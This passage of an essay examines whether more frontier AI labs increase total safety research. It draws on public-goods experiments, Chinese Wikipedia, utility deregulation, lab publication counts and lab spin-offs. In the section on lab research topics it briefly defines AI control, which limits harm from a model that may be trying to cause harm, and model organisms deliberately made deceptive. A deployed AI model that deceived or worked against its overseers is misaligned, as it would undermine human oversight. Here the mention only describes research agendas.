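Critics replied that ten people is not a large group. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 new experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student got 50 tokens a round, so here each additional member did bring new resources. The averages below are again from Nosenzo and colleagues, and the totals are those averages multiplied by the number of tokens.

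| People | Average at a return of 0.3 | Tokens in the fund per round | Average at a return of 0.75 | Tokens in the fund per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 36 | 43% | 86 |
| 10 | 26% | 130 | 44% | 220 |
| 40 | 44% | 880 | 39% | 780 |
| 100 | 40% | 2,000 | 38% | 1,900 |

At the low return, people in the two larger groups gave a bigger share of their tokens than people in the two smaller ones. At the high return, group size did not significantly affect the average share. Total giving rose steeply with group size at both returns, mostly because there were more people with tokens to give.

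Most of these students earned extra credit in an economics course instead of money, and each round lasted several days. If a student forgot to take part in a round, the computer kept all their tokens in the private account, which makes the students look more selfish than they were. Isaac and colleagues also ran three sessions in which groups of 40 played for cash. These groups contributed even more, so the course credit doesn't explain the result.

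Standard theory predicts that nobody in these groups contributes anything, and a token is worth exactly 1 cent to its owner however many the owner has already given away. The experiments therefore can't test Chamberlin's income effect or the rule that compares rivalry with rising costs. They measure how far people depart from self-interest, and whether they depart less in a larger group. A lab's managers answer to investors, so they may depart from it much less than students do.

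Isaac and colleagues suggest that people contribute to encourage others to contribute, an explanation that would also apply to selfish players. At a return of 0.3, someone who puts a token in the fund loses 0.7 cents, and recovers this if the other members put in 2.33 tokens between them. That takes 0.78 tokens from each of three other people but only 0.26 from each of nine. Because a contributor in a larger group needs less from each of the others, trying to encourage them may seem more worthwhile. At a return of 0.75, even three others need to give only 0.11 tokens each, so a larger group can only slightly reduce the amount needed from each person.

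They tested the idea on groups of 40 with a return of 0.03. Each of the others would then have to give 0.83 tokens, about as much as in a group of four at 0.3, and contributions did fall quickly. But the explanation doesn't account for why groups of 40 gave no more at 0.75 than at 0.3, although the higher return should have made encouragement easier.

The length of the game also mattered. In two 40-round games, the average contribution fell from 57.5 percent at the start to 6.8 percent at the end, and in a 60-round game it fell from 51 to 19 percent. Contributions declined more slowly when more rounds remained. This fits the earlier point that labs have less reason to cooperate once they expect someone to win the race soon.

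### Groups the size of the AI industry

Results from groups of 40 or 100 are weak evidence about a field of five or ten labs. Nosenzo and colleagues tested smaller groups, including groups of two and three. They had 364 students play ten rounds with the same partners, with 20 tokens a round.

| Return m | People | Average over ten rounds | Tokens in the fund per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 11% | 9 |
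| 0.3 | 8 | 23% | 37 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 72% | 29 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 55% | 33 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 65% | 52 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 49% | 78 |

The larger group again gave more at the low return, but it gave less at the high return, where the difference between two people and eight was clearly significant. Most groups at the high return contributed 71 to 77 percent in the first round. Pairs maintained this level until shortly before the end, while contributions fell fastest in groups of eight. It seems that people in larger groups were just as willing to cooperate but found it harder to keep doing so.

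Nosenzo and colleagues discuss the "bad apple" as one explanation. Many people contribute only as long as the others do, so a single free rider can lead the whole group to stop contributing. If one person in ten is a free rider by nature, a pair has an 81 percent chance of containing none, but a group of eight has only a 43 percent chance. People in small groups may also feel that their own free riding would provoke the others to stop.

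The total contributed still rose with every added person, because each brought 20 tokens. Groups of eight had four times as many people as groups of two but contributed only 2.7 times as much, because the share of tokens kept out of the fund rose from 28 to 51 percent. If the eight had instead split the two people's 40 tokens and contributed at the same rate, the total would have fallen by about a third. So even when a benefit is entirely non-rival, adding people who split existing resources doesn't guarantee a larger total, at least when cooperation starts out high.

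Which row of the table applies to AI safety depends on how much of a finding's value goes to the lab that funds it. If that share is small, as it probably is for research on rare catastrophes, the experiments suggest that adding a lab would not reduce total shared research. The evidence that it would comes from projects whose funders recover almost all of the cost.

### When members divide the return

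Olson's argument is about large groups in which each member's return from a contribution is tiny. A return of 0.3 isn't tiny, so Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested returns between 0.02 and 0.25 in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, linking four German laboratories over the internet. The 5,160 participants were in groups of 8 to 100, and each had €1.20 a round. With a return of 0.02, groups of 100 gave 13.4 percent of their money on average, and groups of 60 gave 11.1 percent. With a return of 0.04, they gave 22.8 and 20.2 percent. Doubling the return therefore raised contributions far more than adding 40 people did.

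Weimann and colleagues think contributions depend on how easily people can see that cooperation pays. They measure this by m − 1/n, the gap between the return m and the return at which a group of n people would break even. The gap is 0.01 both for 100 people at a return of 0.02 and for 20 people at 0.06, and the two groups gave almost the same share, 13.4 and 12.0 percent. This measure fitted their data better than the alternatives in most of their tests, though its effect was weaker when the gap was large.

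Some of the groups in these experiments differ in size but have the same total return nm, so comparing them shows what happens when members divide a fixed benefit. The table gives totals as multiples of what one person had to spend.

| Experiment | Total return per token | People | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and colleagues | 3 | 4 → 10 | 43% → 26% | 1.7 → 2.6 |
| Weimann and colleagues | 2 | 8 → 100 | 27% → 13% | 2.2 → 13.4 |
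| Weimann and colleagues | 3.6 | 30 → 60 | 26% → 26% | 7.7 → 15.6 |
| Weimann and colleagues | 1.2 | 20 → 60 | 12% → 11% | 2.4 → 6.7 |

Even with full rivalry, the total rose in every row because each newcomer brought new money. But a larger total does not make members better off. Each person receives the average contribution multiplied by the total return, so the amount they receive falls in proportion to the average. Going from 8 people to 100 multiplied the fund by six but halved what each person received from it.

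Dividing a fixed benefit among more people reduces cooperation mostly when groups are small. *Dilemma of Dilemmas* describes three experiments in which Yamagishi held the total return fixed and compared groups of 2 to 501 people. Cooperation fell with size, but mainly among groups of fewer than ten. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* fits this pattern less well. It compares groups of 4, 20 and 40 that played only once. With a fixed total return, the groups of 20 cooperated less than the groups of 4, but the groups of 40 did not. Nobody has a good explanation for such a dip, and it may be chance.

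*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015) found the same split in games played once. Larger groups cooperated more in the token experiment with a fixed m, and less in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation is worth the same to each member whatever the group's size. Most real public goods fall in between, because the first contributions add a lot and later ones add little. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) built these diminishing returns into the game and found that groups of intermediate size cooperated most. Safety research may well follow this pattern, since the first test for a dangerous ability is worth more than the fiftieth. However, the best group size in a laboratory game can't be transferred to an industry.

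### The evidence as a whole

Reviews that pool many experiments find no strong effect of group size on the average contribution. According to Nosenzo and colleagues, Zelmer's 2003 analysis of 27 token experiments found a positive effect, but only at the 10 percent significance level. *Institutions and Cooperation*, a broader meta-analysis of social dilemmas by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, found inconsistent support for any effect. This is expected if the effect is positive in some settings and negative in others, because the average over both would be near zero.

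We can still learn about the total from a weak effect on the average contribution. As in the earlier race example, a sixth lab with its own budget lowers the total only if every lab cuts its contribution by more than a sixth. In the comparisons above between groups with equal endowments, average contributions never fell steeply enough to lower the total.

Jin and colleagues found that communication and sanctions (rewards or punishments for members' behaviour) raised cooperation the most. Labs can talk to each other and sign contracts, which the volunteers in the token experiments mostly couldn't, so they might cooperate more. But larger groups may not set up such arrangements. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let groups form institutions that penalise free riders or commit members to contribute, which earlier experiments had shown to help small groups. When groups had eight or twelve people instead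 of four, they almost never formed these institutions.

This is probably the most worrying experimental result for AI, because the range from four to twelve covers the plausible numbers of frontier labs. It also qualifies the earlier calculation that an agreement on non-rival research gets easier to keep as members join, since a group first has to reach the agreement. SEMATECH's 14 members did reach one, helped by government money and the presence of a foreign rival. AI labs also have lawyers and months to negotiate, so they may not fail as the student groups did.

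The token experiments also leave out competition for customers. Nosenzo and colleagues summarise several experiments on competing sellers, which come closer to it. In one by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, two firms often held back output to keep prices high, as colluding firms would. With more firms, output rose and tended to exceed even what theory predicts for firms that don't collude. In another experiment, prices were higher with two sellers than with three, although theory predicted the same price for both.

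In these results, a third or fourth competitor seems to be enough to undo an agreement among firms. That helps customers, but it suggests that labs would struggle to keep a promise to delay a risky model. The results matter less for pooled research, which depends less on every lab cooperating.

### The blocking of Chinese Wikipedia

In October 2005, the Chinese government blocked access to Chinese Wikipedia from mainland China, so many contributors could no longer edit. Contributors in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere still could. Because the group shrank for a reason unrelated to how much the remaining contributors wanted to write, economists could use the block to study how group size affects voluntary contributions to a public good outside the laboratory.

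In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) found that after mainland China blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, contributors who still had access wrote 42.8 percent less on average. If people contribute less because others are doing the work, these contributors should have written more. Total contributions must have fallen much further, since the blocked contributors' work was also lost. If the block had removed half of a group of equally active contributors, the total would have dropped by 71 percent.

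Zhang and Zhu attribute this to social benefits, arguing that people enjoy writing for and with others more when the group is larger. The contributors who seemed to value these benefits most also cut back the most, which supports this explanation.

The private return to giving that Andreoni described was the same in a group of any size, but this one grows with the group. In the budget example with a small private return, adding a sixth lab lowered each lab's research from 9.1 units to 8.6. If the sixth lab also raised the weight that each lab puts on its own contribution from 0.05 to 0.06, each would do 9.6 units, more than with five labs.

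Another possible reason for the fall is that fewer new articles left contributors with less to do, since much of the work on an encyclopedia is correcting and extending what others have written. The same could happen with research that builds on other labs' findings.

The Chinese Wikipedia block fits the case of a non-rival benefit and members who take their own resources with them when they leave. Contributors did not compete with each other, since one in Taipei lost nothing when one in Beijing wrote a better article. The block also removed readers along with writers, whereas a safety paper already has readers at universities and government institutes, so one more lab enlarges its audience only slightly. Researchers may like having peers who cite them, but their employer decides how many chips they get. The effect of group size is therefore more likely to show in how willingly researchers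 write up their work than in how much work a lab pays for.

### US electric utilities after deregulation

US electric utilities are more like AI labs because they were large firms that paid for research jointly and then began to compete. In the early 1970s they set up the Electric Power Research Institute to do research for the whole industry. Each utility had its own territory, so one utility's better boiler took no customers from another. State regulators also generally let utilities add the cost of research to their customers' bills.

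The Energy Policy Act of 1992 opened the wholesale electricity market to competition, and from 1996 a federal order made utilities carry other companies' power over their lines. Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, reported in 1996 that utilities had cut their research spending by about a third in three years. Research managers named the coming competition as the main reason. They also said research was shifting from joint projects that helped every utility to private ones that might give their own company an advantage.

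The models predict this when a benefit turns from non-rival to rival. The shift towards private projects is better evidence for the models than the fall in spending, because spending could have fallen for other reasons. For example, utilities could no longer count on passing the cost to customers. Suppose joint research costs a utility $10 million and saves it $6 million. If its customers pay $9 million of the cost, the utility gains $5 million. If they pay nothing, it loses $4 million and would leave even if it had no competitors.

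Fuel was also cheap in the 1990s, which made new ways of saving it less valuable, and utilities that didn't know which power plants they would still own in five years had reason to put off long projects. Some of the lost research spending may have had little value, since a firm that can charge research to its customers has little reason to spend carefully. As with SEMATECH, lower spending doesn't prove that the industry learned less. However, Sanyal and Ghosh (2013) found that innovation also fell, on balance, among the companies that made equipment for the utilities.

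Deregulation changed how much utilities competed more than how many there were, so the case provides evidence about rivalry but little about the effect of the number of firms. Unlike the utilities, AI labs have competed from the start and no regulator ever guaranteed their research budgets, so they have no protected joint programme to lose. If the utilities are any guide, labs that come to compete more closely will first cut the shared work that could help a rival win customers.

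Work on preventing accidents might hold up better. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share reports of mishaps, and they kept it going after deregulation. Even when they competed for customers, an accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

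## What AI labs have published and what new labs added

AI labs' own publications are more direct evidence of how labs behave than the behavior of volunteers, encyclopedia writers and electric utilities. Several groups have counted these publications. The counts show fairly clearly which labs publish safety research, but it is much harder to tell whether new labs have added to the total.

### Who publishes

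The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most recent count. It covers papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, such as those on interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). It excludes capability research, papers on hallucination, and model cards (the documents labs publish about each new model). Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, collected the papers up to July 2025. The institute's staff added later ones, along with entries for xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies.

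| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |

(The last row adds up the companies' figures, so a joint paper may count twice.)

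Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 90 percent of these papers. A common way to measure concentration is to square each company's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the sum. For the whole period the result is 3.5, so output is about as concentrated as if three or four equal labs had produced all of it. The figure rose from 2.2 in 2023 to 3.9 in the first five months of 2026. Output became less concentrated mainly because two existing labs, OpenAI and Meta, published more.

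Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies with six US universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. Their definition includes bias, privacy and problems that appear after a model's release. They split credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies produced 255 safety papers and the universities 438.

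The ranking of labs depends on whether one counts safety papers or citations to them. In Strauss and colleagues' data, Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any university, but Anthropic and OpenAI had more citations than Google DeepMind. All three labs had far more citations than any of the universities.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition. ETO says it had to write its own because the field has no widely accepted one. A machine-learning model then selected the articles and wrongly included some. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put safety at only about 2 percent of all AI research from 2018 to 2023.

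According to ETO, authors at US organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Google published 363, Microsoft 326 and IBM 241. The ten most productive companies, which include the German engineering firm Bosch but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, account for about 3 percent of the world total. Companies as a whole are therefore a small part of this much larger and more loosely defined field, although three labs dominate the safety research that AI companies publish about extreme risks.

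That larger field is growing quickly. At the three largest machine-learning conferences, the number of safety papers rose from 26 in 2020 to 744 in 2025. Most of the growth seems to come from people with no ties to the organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety. Those organisations and funders were involved in 5 of 9 safety papers at these conferences in 2019 and in roughly 150 of 950 in 2026. One more lab therefore adds little to the number of papers that other labs can read. It may still add research that universities can't do, since outsiders rarely get to study unreleased frontier models.

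### What the labs study

An older count shows how similar the labs' choices of topic were. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. This is about 2.6 a month, close to the 2.3 a month that the Future of Life Institute's figures give for the same labs in 2023 and 2024. (An earlier version had missed some papers because of a fault in the code.)

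Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. The two topics with no papers were control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm, and the safety of many AI systems interacting.

Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern partly by incentives. Companies gain from safety research that improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulation or makes their products more useful. Delaney and colleagues expected these incentives to remain weak for multi-agent safety, systems that are safe by design, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise harmful to study them.

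Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had staff supervising outside researchers on control and model organisms, according to the Future of Life Institute. Labs can evidently take up neglected topics, but these three took up the same ones at about the same time, so together they may still cover fewer topics than their number suggests.

AI companies still neglect some topics. Strauss and colleagues found only 6 company papers, adjusted for authorship, on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. They blame commercial incentives, because a company that documents such harms may lose customers or be sued. If that is right, a new lab with the same business would avoid the same topics.

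### Output before and after new labs entered

xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek all started in 2023. The nine companies published 22 safety papers that year and 40 the next, and their pace in early 2026 would give about 58 for a full year. The three new labs published none of these papers. Total output rose because older labs published more.

Among the older labs, Anthropic's output almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 papers to 9 before recovering in early 2026. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publishing on generative AI in general declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention competition and DeepMind's new role in building Google's Gemini products as possible reasons. Safety papers held up better, as one would expect if labs mainly withhold research that helps rivals' products.

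### Anthropic

Anthropic is the best-documented spin-off. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, including Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's interpretability team. Almost all of the founders already worked in the field. Anthropic raised $124 million that year, and much of that money was new to the field, but some came from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already funded AI safety and might have spent it on other safety work.

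Within two years, Anthropic had published a mathematical framework for studying transformers (the design behind most language models), the study of helpful and harmless assistants described earlier, along with its data on human preferences, and constitutional AI. Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, is a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

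OpenAI would probably have published some of this work anyway. Olah's team there had already published a series of articles on how small groups of artificial neurons work together, and he continued that work at Anthropic. OpenAI seems to have published little interpretability research for about two years after he left. Then, in May 2023, it published a paper in which it used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in an older model.

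OpenAI's other safety work recovered faster. Jan Leike joined from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead it, and the paper on training models to follow instructions came out the next year. But his move left a vacancy at DeepMind. Vacancies like this pass from lab to lab until one hires someone new to the field, and only then has the spin-off indirectly added a researcher. How long that takes depends on how many suitable people are waiting to enter the field.

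By 2025 Anthropic was publishing almost as many safety papers as the other eight companies combined. The founders' move from OpenAI can't account for all of that output, because Anthropic has hired many more people since. But some of those hires, including Leike, also came from other labs.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven others, who came from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, the University of Toronto and elsewhere. The lab's funding, however, was new and very large. The merger with SpaceX valued xAI at about $250 billion.

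The Future of Life Institute's collection includes no papers from xAI, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. It did find a risk management framework, which xAI published as a draft in February 2025 and in full that August. According to *One week in AI safety* (2026), half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026.

Each lab that xAI hired from lost only a few of its hundreds or thousands of staff, so no effect on its safety output is visible. xAI therefore looks like the indifferent entrant in the earlier models, which contributes no safety research. Whether its entry also reduced other labs' safety research depends on how much that work is worth to them once they face another competitor.

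### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Senior staff left OpenAI for two spin-offs within a short time. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led its long-term safety team with Leike, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. The company raised $1 billion that September and planned not to sell any product until it had built a safe superintelligence. It published no safety papers in its first year. It had no customers to lose, so it had less reason than most labs to keep safety findings secret. But it also had less reason to publish them, since it had no released model to explain or defend.

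Mira Murati left her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024 and announced a new lab, Thinking Machines, in February 2025. Her colleagues there included Lilian Weng, who had run OpenAI's work on safeguards for its products, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Investors soon put in $2 billion. The lab promised to share code, data and methods with outside safety researchers, but its early publications were mostly about training models efficiently and getting consistent answers from them. One exception is a paper Schulman wrote with researchers at Anthropic, which describes tests for contradictions in the written rules that labs give their models.

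OpenAI continued to publish safety research, with 12 papers in 2024, its highest number, and 9 in 2025. Some of the 2024 papers include work by people who had already left. For example, an interpretability paper published that June lists both Sutskever and Leike as authors. Papers can appear months after the experiments, so the count for the year someone leaves is weak evidence of the effect of their departure. A drop after the departures is what one would expect, but the fall from 12 papers to 9 is small enough to be chance.

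In January 2026, several founders of Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI. A count of the researchers a new lab has gained has to subtract those who later return to their former labs.

### Chinese developers

The leading Chinese labs took few people from the Western ones. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. DeepSeek belongs to the owners of a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its chips. It has hired mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities. Both labs brought new money and staff to frontier AI, so they are the entrants closest to the case in which every new lab has its own full budget.

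In the Future of Life Institute's narrow count, DeepSeek and Z.ai published no safety papers and Alibaba published four. ETO's broad count includes 162 articles from Tencent, 125 from Alibaba and 76 from Baidu. Articles by authors in China increased by 365 percent from 2019 to 2024, compared with 66 percent for the United States. ETO leaves out articles that appeared only in Chinese, so the true number is higher. Much of this work is probably about reliability, privacy and security, with little on extreme risks.

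Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also contribute to safety research by publishing the weights of their models, which lets researchers anywhere examine and retrain them. DeepSeek also releases copies saved partway through training, which help researchers see when a behaviour first appears. A lab that has written no safety papers can therefore make other people's safety research easier. Open weights also let users remove a model's safeguards. A count of papers includes neither the help to researchers nor this risk.

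The older labs support outside research more directly. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI give outside researchers free use of their models, and a Google DeepMind fund distributes $5–15 million a year. The institute found no grants or formal mentoring for outside safety researchers at xAI, Mistral or any of the three Chinese companies.

### Does a safety-minded lab lead the others?

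Anthropic justifies its existence partly by its papers, but it also argues that much safety research requires frontier models, and that a lab at the frontier can show competitors that careful practices are commercially viable. It says competitors then copy these practices because customers, regulators and job applicants compare labs. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave interpretability as an example. He said other labs took it up after Anthropic had invested in it, and that Anthropic lost an advantage but the industry benefited.

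The value of such a lab depends on several amounts that a list of its own papers doesn't reveal:

net addition = its papers − papers its staff would have written elsewhere + papers other labs write because of it − papers other labs drop because of it

Suppose a new lab publishes 20 papers a year, 12 of which its staff would have written elsewhere. Other labs imitate it and write 6 more, but they also drop 9, some because they can use its findings and some because they are in more of a hurry. The net addition is 5 papers. Without the imitation it would be −1, so in this example, whether the lab increased total output depends on the claim that it leads others to publish.

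The main objection is that a leader has to keep up with the race, which makes the race faster. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic had "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race", although it also gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety.

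Safety policies are the best-documented case of apparent copying. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published another in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

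The order fits Anthropic's claim, but there were also other causes. The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea in 2023, and the British government asked companies to publish safety policies before its summit that November. Companies then promised such policies at the Seoul summit, and California law has since required them. Anthropic may have shown what such a policy could look like, but governments gave other companies a reason to write one even without its example.

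The most demanding part of these policies, the promise to stop, has since become weaker at four labs, according to the institute.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deploy only models with medium risk or less after safeguards | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Would put development or deployment on hold | First "may", then no commitment (2025) |
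| Anthropic | Pause if safety measures fall behind capabilities | Delay only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical risk level | Continue with safeguards (April 2026) |

Anthropic weakened its promise on this point after two rivals had weakened theirs. It argued that the risk depends on what all developers do, so strict measures by one lab alone could be counterproductive. Its critics say something similar about competition. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of a pause, but only if other well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time. Neither offered to pause first.

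Research methods have spread too. In October 2023 Anthropic published results from sparse autoencoders, a technique that separates the activity inside a model into features people can interpret. OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-4 in June 2024, and in July Google DeepMind released a large free set of sparse autoencoders for its open models. But researchers outside the big labs had published the same idea shortly before Anthropic did, so it isn't clear whom the others followed. Google DeepMind's team found the technique disappointing on practical tasks and gave it lower priority in 2025. That December the team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models.

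Ideas also went the other way. Anthropic built its first assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which some of its founders had helped develop at OpenAI. Meta promised in April 2026 to publish a document describing how its models should behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done. Overall, labs seem quite willing to copy methods and documents, which slows them down little, but much less willing to keep a burdensome promise because one competitor made it first.

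### Why the record can't settle the question

New labs opened in the same years that investors put far more money into AI, models became more dangerous and governments started to ask about safety. Any of these could have raised output at the older labs. Suppose that money and concern alone would have doubled the older labs' output while the number of labs rose from five to nine. Suppose also that each new lab reduced that output by 5 percent and published nothing itself. Total output would then have risen by 63 percent, because 2 × 0.95⁴ is 1.63. Someone looking only at the totals would see research rise with the number of labs, even though the new labs had made it 19 percent lower than it would have been without them.

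The paper counts are also too small to show a modest effect. If papers appear at random at an average rate of 40 a year, the count for a single year will typically differ from that average by about 6. If a new lab reduced output by a tenth, there would be only 4 fewer papers a year. The institute's table covers three full years and part of a fourth, which isn't enough to separate such an effect from chance, even if nothing else had changed.

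Much of the labs' safety research never becomes a paper. If a new competitor makes the other labs more secretive, they publish less even when they do as much research as before. This reduces the amount of research that other labs can use, but not the amount done.

Measuring the safety share of a lab's publications raises similar problems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. The safety share fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But the count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its recent safety results appear. Labs also publish little of the research that makes their frontier models stronger, so safety's share of their publications can differ greatly from its share of their work. The institute's count of Anthropic's safety papers rose from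 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025.

A plain count also gives a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough. Counting citations helps somewhat, but a single paper can greatly change a lab's total. Strauss and colleagues' data omit the paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and would have increased OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters. Many of the paper's citations presumably come from people who used the method to build better products, so they measure more than its value for safety.

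A result can also be published without anyone having checked it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers it examined. A new lab that only repeated other labs' experiments might therefore be very useful, even though it would not increase the number of distinct findings.

### Following researchers from lab to lab

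A better comparison would follow people instead of companies. Researchers sign their papers, so their work can be traced when they change employers. One could compare the safety papers people published before and after moving to a new lab with those of similar people at labs that lost nobody. The same comparison for the colleagues they left behind would show what the old lab lost.

In a hypothetical example, a lab has 40 safety researchers, each of whom co-writes enough papers to earn credit for two a year. Ten leave to start a new lab. Over the same period, output at unaffected labs rises to 2.2 papers per person.

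| Group | People | Before | After | Change compared with unaffected labs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left for the new lab | 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.4 each | +4 |
| Stayed at the old lab | 30 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.5 each | −15 |
| New to the field, hired by the new lab | 20 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 each | +20 |

A study of the founders alone would find a gain of 4 papers a year. It would find a loss of 11 if it also included the people who stayed, and a gain of 9 if it included the new recruits as well. The recruits count in full only if they would not have done safety research otherwise.

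Economists have used both halves of this method. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, followed AI researchers who left universities for companies and found that citations to their work rose at first, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the co-authors left behind when eminent life scientists died unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

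Azoulay and colleagues used deaths because researchers don't choose when to die. A researcher might choose to leave for a new lab because their employer has just cut its safety team, in which case the old lab's output would have fallen even if the new lab had never existed. Non-compete periods could help a little, since they delay some moves for reasons unrelated to the research. Researchers could also study labs that closed or lost most of their staff to a competitor, as Inflection AI did to Microsoft in 2024.

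Someone would still have to judge the papers' quality, ideally without knowing which lab they came from, and labs would have to disclose at least how much safety work they leave unpublished. Even then, the method would miss changes at labs that lost nobody. If such a lab let its researchers publish more for fear that they would leave too, treating it as unaffected would understate what the new lab had added.
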